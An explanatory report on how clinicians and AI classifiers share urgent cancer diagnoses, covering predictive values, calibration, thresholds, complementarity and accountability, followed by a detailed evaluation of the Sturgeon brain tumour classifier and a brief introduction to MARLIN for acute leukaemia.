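# Clinicians and AI classifiers in urgent cancer diagnosis: performance together and responsibility for errors

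## Urgent cancer diagnoses and how a clinician and a classifier can share them

A cancer diagnosis is urgent when doctors have to choose a treatment before the usual tests can finish. They may not yet know whether the patient has cancer, or they may know that but not the exact type, which may decide how much tissue to remove or which drug to give that night. The most reliable tests for the type tend to be slow. An AI classifier is a model that assigns a sample, slide or image to one of a fixed set of categories, usually with a score. It can offer an answer sooner, and the clinician then has to decide how far to trust it. Researchers and hospitals have tried such classifiers in brain surgery, acute leukaemia, prostate cancer and suspected lung cancer.

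### The time limits and the people who work to them

For the type of a brain tumour, the limit is minutes. Brändl, Steiger and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid brain tumor classification from sparse epigenomic data*, divide a typical operation into up to an hour of anaesthesia and positioning, half an hour to reach the tumour, about an hour to remove it and half an hour to close. Only during the removal can a result change how much the surgeon takes out, and the standard genome-wide molecular tests need days or weeks. (Sturgeon, a classifier that works from partial DNA data, is one attempt to fill that gap.)

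Acute leukaemia, a fast-growing cancer of the blood-forming cells, needs to be diagnosed within hours. *Putting the I in AML*, a review of AI in acute myeloid leukaemia (De Marchi, Ciotti and colleagues, 2026), reports that in one subtype, acute promyelocytic leukaemia, any delay brings an immediate risk of death. For suspected lung cancer, the limit is days to weeks between a worrying chest X-ray and the scan and biopsy that confirm the cancer or rule it out.

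Several professions share each of these diagnoses. A pathologist identifies a disease from tissue, usually on a slide under the microscope. During brain surgery, the pathologist examines a fragment the surgeon has just sent over, while the patient stays under anaesthetic. Laboratory scientists extract the DNA and sequence it. A haematologist treats leukaemia and often looks at the blood film too, but identifying the subtype also takes specialists in chromosomes and in genes, who may work in different laboratories. A radiologist reads the chest X-ray and reports to the doctor who asked for it. So the person who sees a classifier's output is often not the person who acts on it. During brain surgery, for example, the surgeon acts on the pathologist's interpretation.

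Researchers score a clinician or a classifier against a reference diagnosis, the one they accept as correct. In urgent cases, this diagnosis often arrives days or weeks after the decision, and it can be wrong. For example, leukaemia specialists count blasts (immature cells) in the bone marrow, and a cutoff of 10% or 20% blasts can separate one diagnosis from another. But De Marchi and colleagues put the agreement between observers on manual counts at a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

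### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the test clears. If 100 of 1,000 patients with suspected acute leukaemia have the urgent subtype, a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity catches 95 of them and misses 5. It clears 855 of the other 900 patients and wrongly flags 45.

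The doctor on the ward sees only a flag or an all-clear and wants to know how likely it is to be right. Of the 140 flags, 95 are right, so the positive predictive value is 68%. Of the 860 all-clears, 855 are right, so the negative predictive value is 99.4%. The remaining 0.6% is the false omission rate, the share of all-clears that are wrong.

Predictive values change with how common the disease is, even when the classifier stays the same. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients have the subtype, the classifier catches 19, misses 1 and wrongly flags 49, so a flag is now correct 28% of the time. All-clears are correct more often than before, 931 times out of 932, but mostly because so few patients have the subtype. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review of 21 studies, advises against ruling out an important finding on a negative AI result alone, since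 a high negative predictive value can coexist with poor sensitivity for subtle abnormalities.

False flags and missed cases also differ in how much harm they can do. Doctors start treating promyelocytic leukaemia on suspicion, so a false flag may lead to some needless doses, but a missed case may be fatal.

### Calibration, thresholds and abstention

A classifier's score helps the clinician only if it is calibrated, meaning it matches how often the classifier is right. Of 100 answers scored 0.9, about 90 should be correct. If only 70 are, the classifier is overconfident, even if its overall accuracy is good. Calibration can worsen when a hospital uses a different scanner or stain from the one used to produce the training data.

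A confidence threshold is the score that an answer must reach before a laboratory reports it or a clinician acts on it. Below the threshold, the classifier abstains and the clinician proceeds without it, having lost a little time. Raising the threshold usually removes wrong answers but always risks removing right ones too. Any accuracy figure that leaves out the abstentions covers only the cases the classifier answered.

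A model that predicts the subtype of an acute leukaemia from the blood count and basic blood chemistry shows how much this can matter. Researchers tested it on 6,206 patients in 20 centres, and its AUC was 0.94 for acute myeloid leukaemia and 0.98 for the promyelocytic subtype. (AUC is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5.) But De Marchi and colleagues point out that these figures hold only at a threshold that left 71–93% of cases unclassified. Without the threshold, the AUC for acute myeloid leukaemia was 0.84. A hospital that adopted the model because of its best figures would get no answer for at least seven patients in ten. The model could still be useful, since the blood count is cheap and already available, as long as nobody takes the lack of an answer as an all-clear.

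### Complementarity

Complementarity means that a clinician and a model perform better together than either does alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) argued for this standard because many earlier studies had credited AI explanations with improving teamwork when the AI was significantly more accurate than both the person and the team. The person in those studies would have done better by copying the AI's answers.

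Medical studies often compare clinicians using AI with clinicians alone, but not with the AI alone. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and reported that clinicians' sensitivity was 0.66 without AI and 0.79 with it, and their specificity was 0.82 without AI and 0.87 with it. The overall difference was not statistically significant. Even a significant difference would not have shown complementarity, in which clinicians and AI together perform better than either alone, because the AI might have done as well by itself.

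To illustrate what complementarity requires, suppose a clinician and a model each judge the same 200 yes-or-no slides. The clinician is wrong on 30 slides and the model on 20, including 3 that both get wrong.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 153 | 17 | 170 |
| Clinician wrong | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The clinician and the classifier disagree on 44 slides. With yes-or-no answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the number of disagreements is the sum of their errors minus twice the errors they share: 30 + 20 − (2 × 3) = 44. This rule appears in a proof in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026).

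If the clinician always follows the model, the team gets 180 answers right, including 153 where both are right and 27 where only the model is. To do better, the clinician must settle at least 28 of the 44 disagreements correctly, or 64%. Choosing at random would settle about 22 correctly, for a total of 175, which is worse than the model alone. The team can get at most 197 right, because in the three cases where both make the same error, no disagreement alerts anyone to it.

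Shared errors can quickly shrink the room for improvement. If the clinician's errors had nothing to do with the model's, we would expect both to be wrong on three of the 200 slides (15% of 10% of 200). Suppose instead that some slides are hard for anyone, and both are wrong on 15. Each is as accurate as before, but they now disagree on only 20 slides, the most they can get right together falls to 185, and the clinician has to get at least 16 of the 20 right to beat the model. This is a reason to ask what is supposed to make the two differ. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) discusses work by Rastogi and colleagues, who want developers to name a concrete source of the difference, such as access to different information. A brain tumour classifier that works from chemical marks on DNA has information that the pathologist cannot get from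 a microscope, whereas a slide classifier works from the same image as the pathologist.

The team can benefit from the clinician and the model making different errors only if someone can tell which of them is right when they disagree. Suppose the clinician in the example overrules the model on 20 of the 44 disagreements. If 12 of those decisions are right and 8 wrong, the team scores 184. If 8 are right and 12 wrong, it scores 176.

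Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that a team that always keeps an answer both members agree on is more accurate than either member exactly when it settles disagreements correctly more often than not, both when it sides with the clinician and when it sides with the model. They then looked at seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's and decided again. In three of them, the team was more accurate than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone. In one of these three, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of growths in the bowel. The endoscopists alone were right 77% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 80%. When the endoscopists switched to the AI's answer, they were right 827 times and wrong 540 times.

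In all four failures, the AI performed better than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which clinicians working with a much better model lose the habit of correcting it. But their counts fit another explanation at least as well, which is that clinicians corrected the model too often. In a study of knee scans, radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of 507 disagreements with the model, and were wrong in 238 of those 440. The other three failures show the same pattern. All four studies used simulated AI output, so they are weak evidence about any real device.

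In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found the same split between strong and weak partners across 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two partners, by 0.23 standard deviations. When the person was the stronger partner, the team outperformed the person by 0.46 standard deviations; when the AI was stronger, the team fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. Showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference, so a well-calibrated score may not be enough to improve a team's performance.

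People may learn when to trust their own judgement over an AI's if they are told afterwards which was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind that analysis and found that only 10 included any such feedback. Teams with feedback seemed to do better, particularly when the AI also explained its answers, but the evidence is tentative and no experiment had varied the feedback itself. Feedback works best when it is accurate and quick. In urgent cancer diagnosis, the reference diagnosis comes late and may go to a different department, so a pathologist could use a classifier for a year and learn little about when to overrule it unless the hospital arranges to send the pathologist the results.

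### Ways of dividing the work

With AI as first look, the clinician sees the model's output from the start of the review. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) lists this among the three most common arrangements in studies of clinical decisions, along with showing the output later and showing it only on request. It is fast, which matters when a patient is on the operating table. The danger is automation bias, in which wrong advice leads clinicians into errors they would otherwise have avoided. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathology experts relied more on the AI under time pressure.

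When AI serves as a double-check, the clinician makes a judgement before seeing its output and may then revise that judgement. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* described choosing to work this way. They read the chest X-ray, form a view, consult the AI and look at the X-ray again. A hospital can also make this order part of its routine. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, human readers decided on every mammogram without seeing the AI's opinion. If they decided against recalling a woman but the AI favoured recall, two or three senior readers reviewed the mammogram, so the AI could lead to additional recalls but could not cancel any.

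It is unclear whether accuracy depends on the AI giving its opinion before or after the clinician. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of general diagnosis with a language model, found that, compared with using conventional resources, clinicians scored 9.9 percentage points higher when the AI gave the first opinion and 6.8 points higher when it gave the second. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The trial did not study cancer or a classifier, so it is only weak evidence for urgent cancer diagnosis.

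In prioritisation, the classifier's output determines which cases a clinician reads first. A clinician still reads every case, and the harm from a wrong score is delay. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes a variant that goes further, in which the AI result determines how many people, if any, read the images.

In the remaining arrangement, the classifier reports some results without a clinician. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) does this for some suspected skin cancers with DERM, a classifier for magnified photographs of moles and other lesions. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on new technology, recommended DERM for three years of use while researchers gather more evidence. A dermatologist reviews the lesions that DERM flags as cancerous or pre-cancerous. Patients whose lesions it classes as benign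 can leave the urgent pathway without any clinician's review, but those with black or brown skin get an extra human check because there is less evidence for them. NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use* reports that only 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer.

The developer, Skin Analytics (2026), puts DERM's accuracy in ruling out skin cancer at 99.5%. If this is a negative predictive value, it should be compared with 94%, because only 6% of referrals are cancer and calling every one benign would be right 94% of the time. DERM improves on that, but by less than 99.5% suggests, and the number of cancers missed would be a more useful figure. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026), a report from a dermatology congress, covers 8,391 patients on the autonomous pathway at two hospital sites. The pathway discharged 31% of patients at one site and 25% at the other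 without a clinician's review. False negatives were rare and the researchers found no adverse outcomes during follow-up, though slow-growing cancers can take longer to become apparent. The British Association of Dermatologists was not persuaded when NICE made its recommendation. In a statement carried in The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*, it asked that every patient have some input from a dermatologist until there is better evidence.

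### Accountability and liability

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and answer for it to a patient, an employer, a regulator or a court. Liability is the legal obligation to compensate for harm. A pathologist who signs a wrong report has to account for it even if the patient was not harmed. If carelessness did cause harm, the hospital may have to pay compensation, even if no manager saw the slide. A classifier can bear neither duty, so each must fall to a person or an organisation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discuss accountability but rarely test it.

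How a hospital divides the work between clinician and classifier affects what has to be explained after an error and who can explain it. In both first-look and double-check arrangements, a clinician signs the report. A double-check can also leave a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the AI's answer, which helps an investigator find where the error arose. Responsibility is less clear when a model prioritises cases. If a radiologist reads a film correctly but three weeks too late, the harm came from the film's place in the queue, and somebody chose to let a model set that queue. When DERM discharges a patient, no clinician has judged the lesion, and the people who can explain the decision are those who built, approved and deployed the system.

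## Sturgeon: identifying a brain tumour during the operation

Sturgeon is a classifier that identifies the type of a brain or spinal cord tumour from a small, random part of its DNA. A Dutch team introduced it in 2023 to let surgeons know the tumour type while they can still change how much tissue they remove. The Princess Máxima Center, a Dutch children's cancer hospital, now uses it during operations. Researchers elsewhere have tested it alongside newer classifiers of the same kind.

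### How much tumour to remove

Surgeons must weigh the chance that any tumour left behind will grow back against the risk that further cutting will damage the surrounding brain. Some children, for example, temporarily stop speaking after surgery at the back of the brain, a complication called cerebellar mutism. In a statement carried by Physics World, the neurosurgeon Eelco Hoving said that surgeons sometimes leave a small remnant on purpose to avoid such damage. If the tumour later turns out to be aggressive, the patient may need a second operation.

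How much risk a surgeon should accept to remove more of a tumour depends on its type. Doctors consider diffuse midline glioma with a particular histone H3 mutation incurable, so the surgeon's main aims are to obtain tissue for diagnosis and protect the patient's quality of life. Several studies link complete removal of atypical teratoid/rhabdoid tumour (AT/RT), a fast-growing childhood cancer, to longer survival, which gives the surgeon a reason to accept more risk. In medulloblastoma, another childhood cancer, removing the last visible remnant seems to add little to survival once nearly all the tumour is out. But medulloblastoma and AT/RT can look alike on MRI, so two children with similar scans may need different operations.

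The type matters in adults too. Complete removal seems to lengthen survival in some molecular subtypes of glioblastoma, the most common aggressive brain cancer in adults, but not in others.

### What a frozen section can show

Surgeons have traditionally relied on the frozen section during the operation. The laboratory freezes a fragment of tissue, cuts it into thin slices and stains them, and a pathologist examines them under the microscope. Some hospitals use a smear instead, spreading the tissue on a slide. Either method can usually show whether the fragment contains tumour, roughly how much, and the tumour's broad category.

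The broad category a frozen section gives may not be enough. Eelkman Rooda, Sie and colleagues (2026) report in *The emerging role of intraoperative nanopore sequencing on the neurosurgical strategy* that frozen sections at the Princess Máxima Center often identify a child's tumour only as "embryonal", a group that includes both medulloblastoma and AT/RT. They add that accuracy depends heavily on the pathologist's expertise. Cotter, Szymanski and colleagues (2022) point out in *Intraoperative Diagnosis for Pediatric Brain Tumors* that some children's pathologists see brain tumours much more often than others.

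The World Health Organization now defines many brain tumours partly by their molecular features, so even an expert cannot see every distinction under the microscope. One of the most useful of these features is DNA methylation, the pattern of small chemical tags attached to the DNA. Cells pass this pattern on when they divide, so the tumour keeps a trace of the kind of cell it grew from. Brändl and colleagues report that the current version of the standard methylation classifier, developed in Heidelberg, distinguishes up to 184 categories.

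The standard classifier needs data from a microarray, a chip that measures methylation at hundreds of thousands of fixed sites, and hospitals often send the tissue to a specialist centre that processes samples in batches. *ROBIN* (Deacon, Cahyani and colleagues, 2025) reports that results in Nottingham took 33 days on average and never less than 19. It also describes a child whose surgeon removed only part of a tumour while its type was uncertain. Nineteen days after the operation, the laboratory identified the tumour as an ependymoma, which surgeons usually try to remove completely, and the child had to have another operation.

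### From a piece of tissue to a score

To use Sturgeon, the team splits a piece of tumour about 5 millimetres on each side. One part goes for frozen section and the other to a laboratory, which extracts the DNA in 17 to 20 minutes.

The second part may contain too much normal tissue, and there is no time to check beforehand. After its fourth live operation, the Dutch team began extracting DNA from up to three places in the sample at once when possible. Meanwhile, the pathologist examined tissue from the same places and phoned the laboratory to say which one to sequence. The pathologist therefore influences the result before the classifier receives any data.

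The laboratory then loads the DNA into a nanopore sequencer, a device small enough to sit beside a laptop. The sequencer draws single strands of DNA through tiny pores and records changes in an electric current. Methylated and unmethylated DNA change the current differently, so the device reads the sequence and the methylation at the same time.

After 20 to 45 minutes, the sequencer has read only scattered stretches of the genome, covering between 0.5% and 4% of the roughly 450,000 sites on the standard microarray, and nobody can predict which sites those will be. The sequencer usually reads a site no more than once, so the data show only whether that one copy was methylated.

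Earlier software dealt with this by training a new model during each operation, using the sites that had been measured. Sturgeon's developers trained their model in advance. They started from 2,801 microarray profiles of tumours and normal tissue and simulated short sequencing runs on each. The simulation kept only the sites in random stretches of the genome and reversed 10% of their values to imitate errors. The developers generated 36.8 million simulated runs for training and 4.2 million for validation. The training runs prepared the model for missing data, but they all came from the same 2,801 samples, so the model could not learn to recognise tumour types absent from that set.

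The model is a fairly small neural network. It takes in 428,643 sites, passes them through two layers of 256 and 128 units, and produces a score for each of 91 categories, some of which are normal tissue. The developers trained four such networks on different parts of the data. In use, all four score the sample, and Sturgeon reports the result from the network with the highest score. This takes seconds on a laptop.

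The developers also calibrated the scores with temperature scaling. This method divides a network's raw outputs by a single number, chosen to bring the scores as close as possible to how often the network is right, and leaves the order of the categories unchanged. The average gap between score and accuracy fell from 0.025 to 0.002 on simulated runs from samples the networks had not seen.

That is excellent calibration, but it will probably be worse in a hospital because real samples differ from simulated ones. The developers also calibrated each network separately, so reporting the most confident of the four favours whichever network's confidence is too high for that sample.

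### Choosing the confidence threshold

The developers then tested the effect of the threshold using 68 children's tumours from the Princess Máxima Center that the standard microarray classifier had identified with confidence. They simulated 500 sequencing runs for each tumour, or 34,000 in all. The table shows the results after the equivalent of 25 and 50 minutes of sequencing.

| | 25 min, threshold 0.80 | 25 min, threshold 0.95 | 50 min, threshold 0.80 | 50 min, threshold 0.95 |
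|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.3% | 86.2% | 97.1% | 90.8% |
| Wrong | 2.0% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| No answer | 2.7% | 13.3% | 1.6% | 8.7% |

The developers report that 13.8% of runs were unanswered at 25 minutes with a threshold of 0.95, but that would make the column add up to 100.5%. Their figure equals the share of runs without a correct answer, so it probably includes the 0.5% that were wrong. Subtracting those gives the 13.3% in the table. The 8.7% at 50 minutes was also calculated by subtraction.

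In 1,000 runs at 25 minutes, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 prevents 15 wrong answers and withholds 91 correct ones, about six for every error avoided. The share of remaining answers that are right is 99.4%, compared with 97.9% at the lower threshold.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the consequences of abstentions and wrong answers. When Sturgeon abstains, the surgeon still has the frozen section, and the laboratory can keep sequencing. By 50 minutes, Sturgeon gives a correct answer in nearly 91% of runs at the stricter threshold. A wrong answer could do more harm, especially if it leads the surgeon to remove tissue that the patient needed. Wrongly leaving tumour behind is also serious, but a second operation can sometimes correct it. A single threshold for all 91 categories does not account for this difference between the two errors.

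The percentages also make the risk look more evenly spread across tumours than it was. At the time point between the two in the table, 141 of the 155 wrong answers came from two tumours. Sturgeon was wrong in about one in seven runs on those two and almost never on the other 66. In one, it confused group 4 medulloblastoma with group 3, and in the other it confused two closely related types of glioma. The 34,000 runs are therefore good evidence of how the random choice of sites affects the answer, but they come from only 68 tumours.

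These were also the easier cases. The hospital had 26 more tumours that the standard classifier could not identify with confidence, even from a full microarray. For 11 of them, Sturgeon reached the final diagnosis in most simulated runs, but often only after more sequencing.

### Results on real tumours

The developers next sequenced 27 stored samples of children's tumours. Sturgeon gave the correct category a score above 0.95 within the equivalent of 25 minutes of sequencing for 24 of them, and within 35 minutes for the other three.

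Sturgeon performed less well in a larger test of 415 public sequencing runs from 382 tumours, some of them from adults. Another group had processed these runs with different software. Sturgeon's top category was correct in 383 runs, or 92%, but only 252 of those correct answers reached the 0.95 threshold, as did 8 wrong answers. At that threshold, a hospital would have had no answer in 155 runs, or 37%, and 3% of the answers it did get would have been wrong. In the simulation, the comparable figures were 13% and 0.6%.

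An error rate of 3% is still below the 5% implied by a threshold of 0.95. Four of the eight errors came from repeated runs on one tumour, which a rival classifier, nanoDx, also got wrong. A tumour misclassified four times probably has unusual methylation, so sequencing it again may repeat the error. In the fifth error, Sturgeon recognised a tumour of the pituitary gland but gave the wrong hormone. The developers did not explain the other three.

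The live test covered 25 operations, 20 on children at the Princess Máxima Center and 5 on adults in Amsterdam. Sturgeon identified 18 tumours correctly with at most 45 minutes of sequencing and reached no confident diagnosis in the other 7. It took less than 90 minutes to go from receiving the tissue to the result.

None of the 18 answers was wrong, but a classifier that was wrong 15% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 18 right. The test also could not show whether Sturgeon improved the operations, because the researchers withheld the results from the surgeons in all but two cases. In those two, Sturgeon confirmed the ependymoma that the frozen section had already suggested and identified its subtype.

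### Samples with little tumour and types missing from training

In four of the seven unanswered cases, the cause was too little tumour in the sample. The developers studied this by mixing simulated tumour data with data from normal tissue. As the share of tumour fell, Sturgeon abstained more often, and below about 50% it increasingly classified the sample as normal tissue. It rarely classified a sample as the wrong tumour type. More sequencing helped little because it adds normal DNA as well as tumour DNA.

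So a confident result of "normal tissue" should not reassure anyone. Some of the first live samples gave that result even though the surgeon had taken them from a tumour. Samples containing a lot of normal tissue are fairly common in children. In 44 earlier operations at the hospital, pathologists judged the sample to be less than half tumour in 6 cases and about half in another 5.

Sturgeon also has difficulty when its training data do not include the patient's type of tumour. It has no category for "something else", so it has to divide its score among the wrong categories. Ideally, none of them reaches the threshold. This happened in one live operation on a germinoma, a germ cell tumour that was not on its list. Two more of the seven unanswered cases were unusual tumours.

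Sturgeon was trained on a reference set published in 2018, and researchers have recognised many more tumour types since then. The developers say retraining would be straightforward, but until a hospital does it, Sturgeon cannot identify the newer types.

### Newer classifiers and how they compare

Other groups have built classifiers for the same kind of data. Brändl and colleagues developed one called MethyLYZR. Rapid-CNS2, from a group in Heidelberg, trains a new model for each sample using the random forest method, which combines the votes of many decision trees. (MARLIN applies methylation sequencing to acute leukaemia.)

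Deacon and colleagues' system, ROBIN, runs three classifiers on the same sample: Sturgeon, a neural network called CrossNN, and the random forest from Rapid-CNS2. It displays all three results as the data come in. In 38 of 50 operations (76%), at least two classifiers gave the same confident classification within an hour of sequencing. After 24 hours, the classification was correct in 45 cases (90%). Most errors involved samples with little tumour or tumour types missing from the training data.

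ROBIN also showed that Sturgeon tended to misclassify tumours with high confidence and sometimes switched to another category as more data arrived. If staff check the score every few minutes and act the first time it passes the 0.80 or 0.95 threshold, each check is another chance to act on an early error. The simulations checked the score at fixed times, so they may understate that risk.

Agreement among ROBIN's three classifiers offers some protection against error, but less than agreement among three independent opinions would. All three learned from the same reference data, so gaps in that data can affect them all.

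In *Diagnostic evaluation of long-read nanopore sequencing for pediatric CNS tumors*, Ferreyra Vega, Kwan and colleagues (2026) ran six classifiers on tumours from 20 Swedish children and compared each classifier's top answer with the diagnosis under the World Health Organization's 2021 rules. They found that classifiers made some of the same errors.

| Classifier | Top answer matched the diagnosis | Score above the study's high-confidence threshold |
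|---|---|---|
| MNP-Flex | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Rapid-CNS2 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| M-PACT | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Sturgeon | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| NanoDx | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| PanNanoDx | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

With only 20 tumours, a difference of two could easily be due to chance, so the pattern of errors is more informative. All six classifiers were right about every ependymoma and medulloblastoma. Sturgeon, NanoDx and PanNanoDx were wrong about the same two high-grade gliomas, and on one of them all three gave the same wrong answer. That sample was almost entirely tumour, so normal tissue cannot have caused the mistake. Anyone who took the three classifiers' agreement as proof would have been misled, although two of the three gave low scores.

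Sturgeon's scores were less useful for spotting its errors. One of its two wrong classifications scored above 0.95 and the other between 0.80 and 0.95. One error misclassified a glioma without the histone H3 mutation as an H3-mutant diffuse midline glioma. Because doctors consider that type incurable, a surgeon who believed the result might have stopped operating too early.

The last column of the table shows why a hospital cannot use one classifier's threshold for another. PanNanoDx matched the diagnosis as often as Sturgeon but rarely reached a high score. Thresholds can differ even between versions of the same classifier. Rapid-CNS2 originally used 0.30, while the version in ROBIN uses 0.70.

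The Swedish samples were also easier to classify than samples taken during an operation. Ferreyra Vega and colleagues used stored frozen tissue and sequenced it for 72 hours. When they repeated the analysis with much less data, equal to reading the genome once, the classifiers still matched the diagnosis in 90% to 100% of cases. But they estimate that collecting even this much data would take about two hours, and the amount is roughly eight to thirty times what Sturgeon's developers expected to have during surgery.

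### The pathologist between the classifier and the surgeon

At the Princess Máxima Center, the classifier's result goes to the pathologist, who weighs it against the frozen section, the scans and the patient's history. The pathologist then gives the surgeon a combined diagnosis, and the surgeon decides how much to remove. Eelkman Rooda and colleagues describe this as keeping two humans in the loop.

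Surgeons usually continue operating during the analysis and need the result before they reach the part of the tumour next to vital structures. The hospital therefore sends tissue as soon as the surgeon has exposed the tumour, and Eelkman Rooda and colleagues report that the result then arrives early enough. But in the typical operation that Brändl and colleagues describe, removal takes about an hour, so a result after 90 minutes would be too late. Sturgeon is more likely to help in long operations than in short ones.

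The classifier and the pathologist can sometimes correct each other. In Nottingham, sequencing identified a melanoma that the pathologist had not recognised on the smear. One classifier classified some samples of astrocytoma, a common type of glioma, as normal tissue, and the smear can help show that such a sample contains tumour.

The pathologist may also need to consider more than methylation. In four astrocytomas, both the methylation class and the smear suggested a low-grade tumour, but the same sequencing data showed that the tumours had lost the genes CDKN2A and CDKN2B, which placed them in the most aggressive grade. The classifier had identified the tumour type correctly, but a surgeon told only the type would not have known how dangerous the tumours were.

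Sturgeon's developers suggest that a pathologist's review could make the 0.95 threshold unnecessary. In their simulation, lowering the threshold to 0.80 at 25 minutes raises the number of wrong answers from 5 to 20 per 1,000 runs. The pathologist would have to catch 15 of those 20 to match the higher threshold's error rate. The pathologist would also have to reject fewer than 91 of the 953 correct answers for the lower threshold to bring any gain.

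Nobody has tested whether pathologists can catch Sturgeon's errors, and there is reason to doubt it. Many of its confident errors are between closely related tumour types, such as group 3 and group 4 medulloblastoma, and a pathologist looking at a frozen section can often identify either only as an "embryonal tumour". A pathologist might well object to a more obvious error, such as a pituitary tumour diagnosis for a sample from the spine.

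None of these studies compared pathologists with and without the classifier on the same tumours, so they cannot show complementarity.

Cost is unlikely to stop hospitals from using the method. Eelkman Rooda and colleagues estimate that the sequencer costs about $3,000 and each case $700 to $1,200. At those prices many hospitals could set up the test themselves, and Europe and Britain have special rules for tests made in hospitals.

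### How often the result changes the operation

Eelkman Rooda and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a tumour in the fourth ventricle, a fluid-filled space at the back of the brain. The MRI scan suggested an embryonal tumour but could not distinguish medulloblastoma from AT/RT. The frozen section pointed towards AT/RT but did not rule out an aggressive form of medulloblastoma. Sequencing also pointed to AT/RT, and the surgeon kept operating until a scan showed no visible tumour.

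The case shows how a classifier can strengthen a diagnosis the pathologist already favours, but it does not show that the classifier changed a decision. Eelkman Rooda and colleagues accept that some surgeons would have operated just as extensively on the basis of the scan and the frozen section alone. The added confidence may still help a surgeon working next to the brainstem, but only if the classifier is right.

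They also state that a molecular result during surgery changes the surgeon's strategy in about 10% to 20% of cases. They cite three studies, which support the figure unevenly:

- Djirackor and colleagues published the earliest study, in 2021, two years before Sturgeon appeared. They used the older approach of training a model for each patient during the operation, so their results cannot tell us how Sturgeon affects surgeons.
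- The second is the Nottingham study of ROBIN. Deacon and colleagues kept the sequencing results from the clinical teams, as the study's ethical approval required, so no surgeon could have changed strategy because of them. They describe cases in which the result might have helped, but that is a judgement made afterwards.
- The third comes from the Princess Máxima Center itself. Sie, Eelkman Rooda and colleagues, in *How ‘Sturgeon’ guides the surgeon in pediatric neuro-oncology*, report that Sturgeon supported the planned approach in most cases and led to a meaningful change in others.

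The figure for Sturgeon itself comes from one hospital, and several of the people who reported it, including Hoving, also helped to develop or test the classifier. A change in one case out of five or ten still seems plausible. But how often surgeons change their plan depends on how uncertain the diagnosis was beforehand. A hospital with less expertise in brain pathology might see more changes, and some of them might be mistakes.

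A better test would record the surgeon's plan before the result arrives and compare it with what the surgeon then does. Eelkman Rooda and colleagues recommend such studies. The test would also need the final diagnosis, because a change of plan is an improvement only if it suits the tumour the patient has.

### Whether patients live longer or with less disability

None of these studies shows that patients live longer or have less disability when the surgeon has a classifier's answer. The closest evidence is from Sie and colleagues, who found that the use of Sturgeon was associated with fewer repeat operations. This outcome matters to patients, but the association could have other causes, such as differences between the patients or improvements in surgery over the same period.

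Even a perfect classifier would help only to the extent that the amount of tumour removed affects the patient's outcome, which is uncertain for several tumour types. McAbee, Laird and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical resection in medulloblastoma*, note that many specialists agree on "maximal safe" removal as the goal. Eelkman Rooda and colleagues reply, in effect, that surgeons disagree about what "safe" means, depending on their experience and how they weigh disability against survival. Many studies also collect no reports from patients about their lives afterwards.

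The doubts are greatest for medulloblastoma, which has four main molecular groups. Patients in the WNT group usually do very well with further treatment, so the surgeon has good reason to stop once nearly all the tumour is out. In the SHH group, leaving some tumour behind seems to raise the risk of death only modestly, and the increase could be due to chance. One of the largest studies of group 3 found that the extent of removal may have only a limited effect. In group 4, results tend to be better after complete removal, but the difference is not statistically significant. Eelkman Rooda and colleagues think a molecular result could most plausibly justify removing more tumour in group 4, but Sturgeon misclassified group 4 tumours as group 3 in some of its simulated runs.

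Researchers often count a tumour remnant of more than 1.5 square centimetres as a worse surgical result. That limit comes from scans of past patients, and a surgeon can hardly measure the remnant during the operation. Other features, such as spread to other parts of the nervous system or certain genetic changes, can matter more than the tumour's molecular group, but the sparse sequencing data available during surgery do not reveal them.

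The case for removing as much of the tumour as possible is stronger for AT/RT and for embryonal tumour with multilayered rosettes (ETMR), a rare cancer with a median survival of less than two years. Nearly all the long-term survivors of ETMR had their tumours completely removed. But surgeons can remove the whole tumour only when it is accessible, and patients with accessible tumours might have lived longer even without complete removal.

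Eelkman Rooda and colleagues warn that once more hospitals have adopted the method and surgeons regard it as standard, it may be too late to run a well-controlled trial. They suggest comparing similar patients across several hospitals and recording neurological damage, repeat operations and quality of life as reported by patients.

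## MARLIN: naming the subtype of an acute leukaemia within hours

MARLIN is a classifier that identifies the subtype of an acute leukaemia from its DNA methylation, using the same kind of sparse nanopore data as Sturgeon. A team at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston developed it and has obtained results within two to four hours. For now, the team runs MARLIN alongside the standard tests and does not rely on it to choose treatment.

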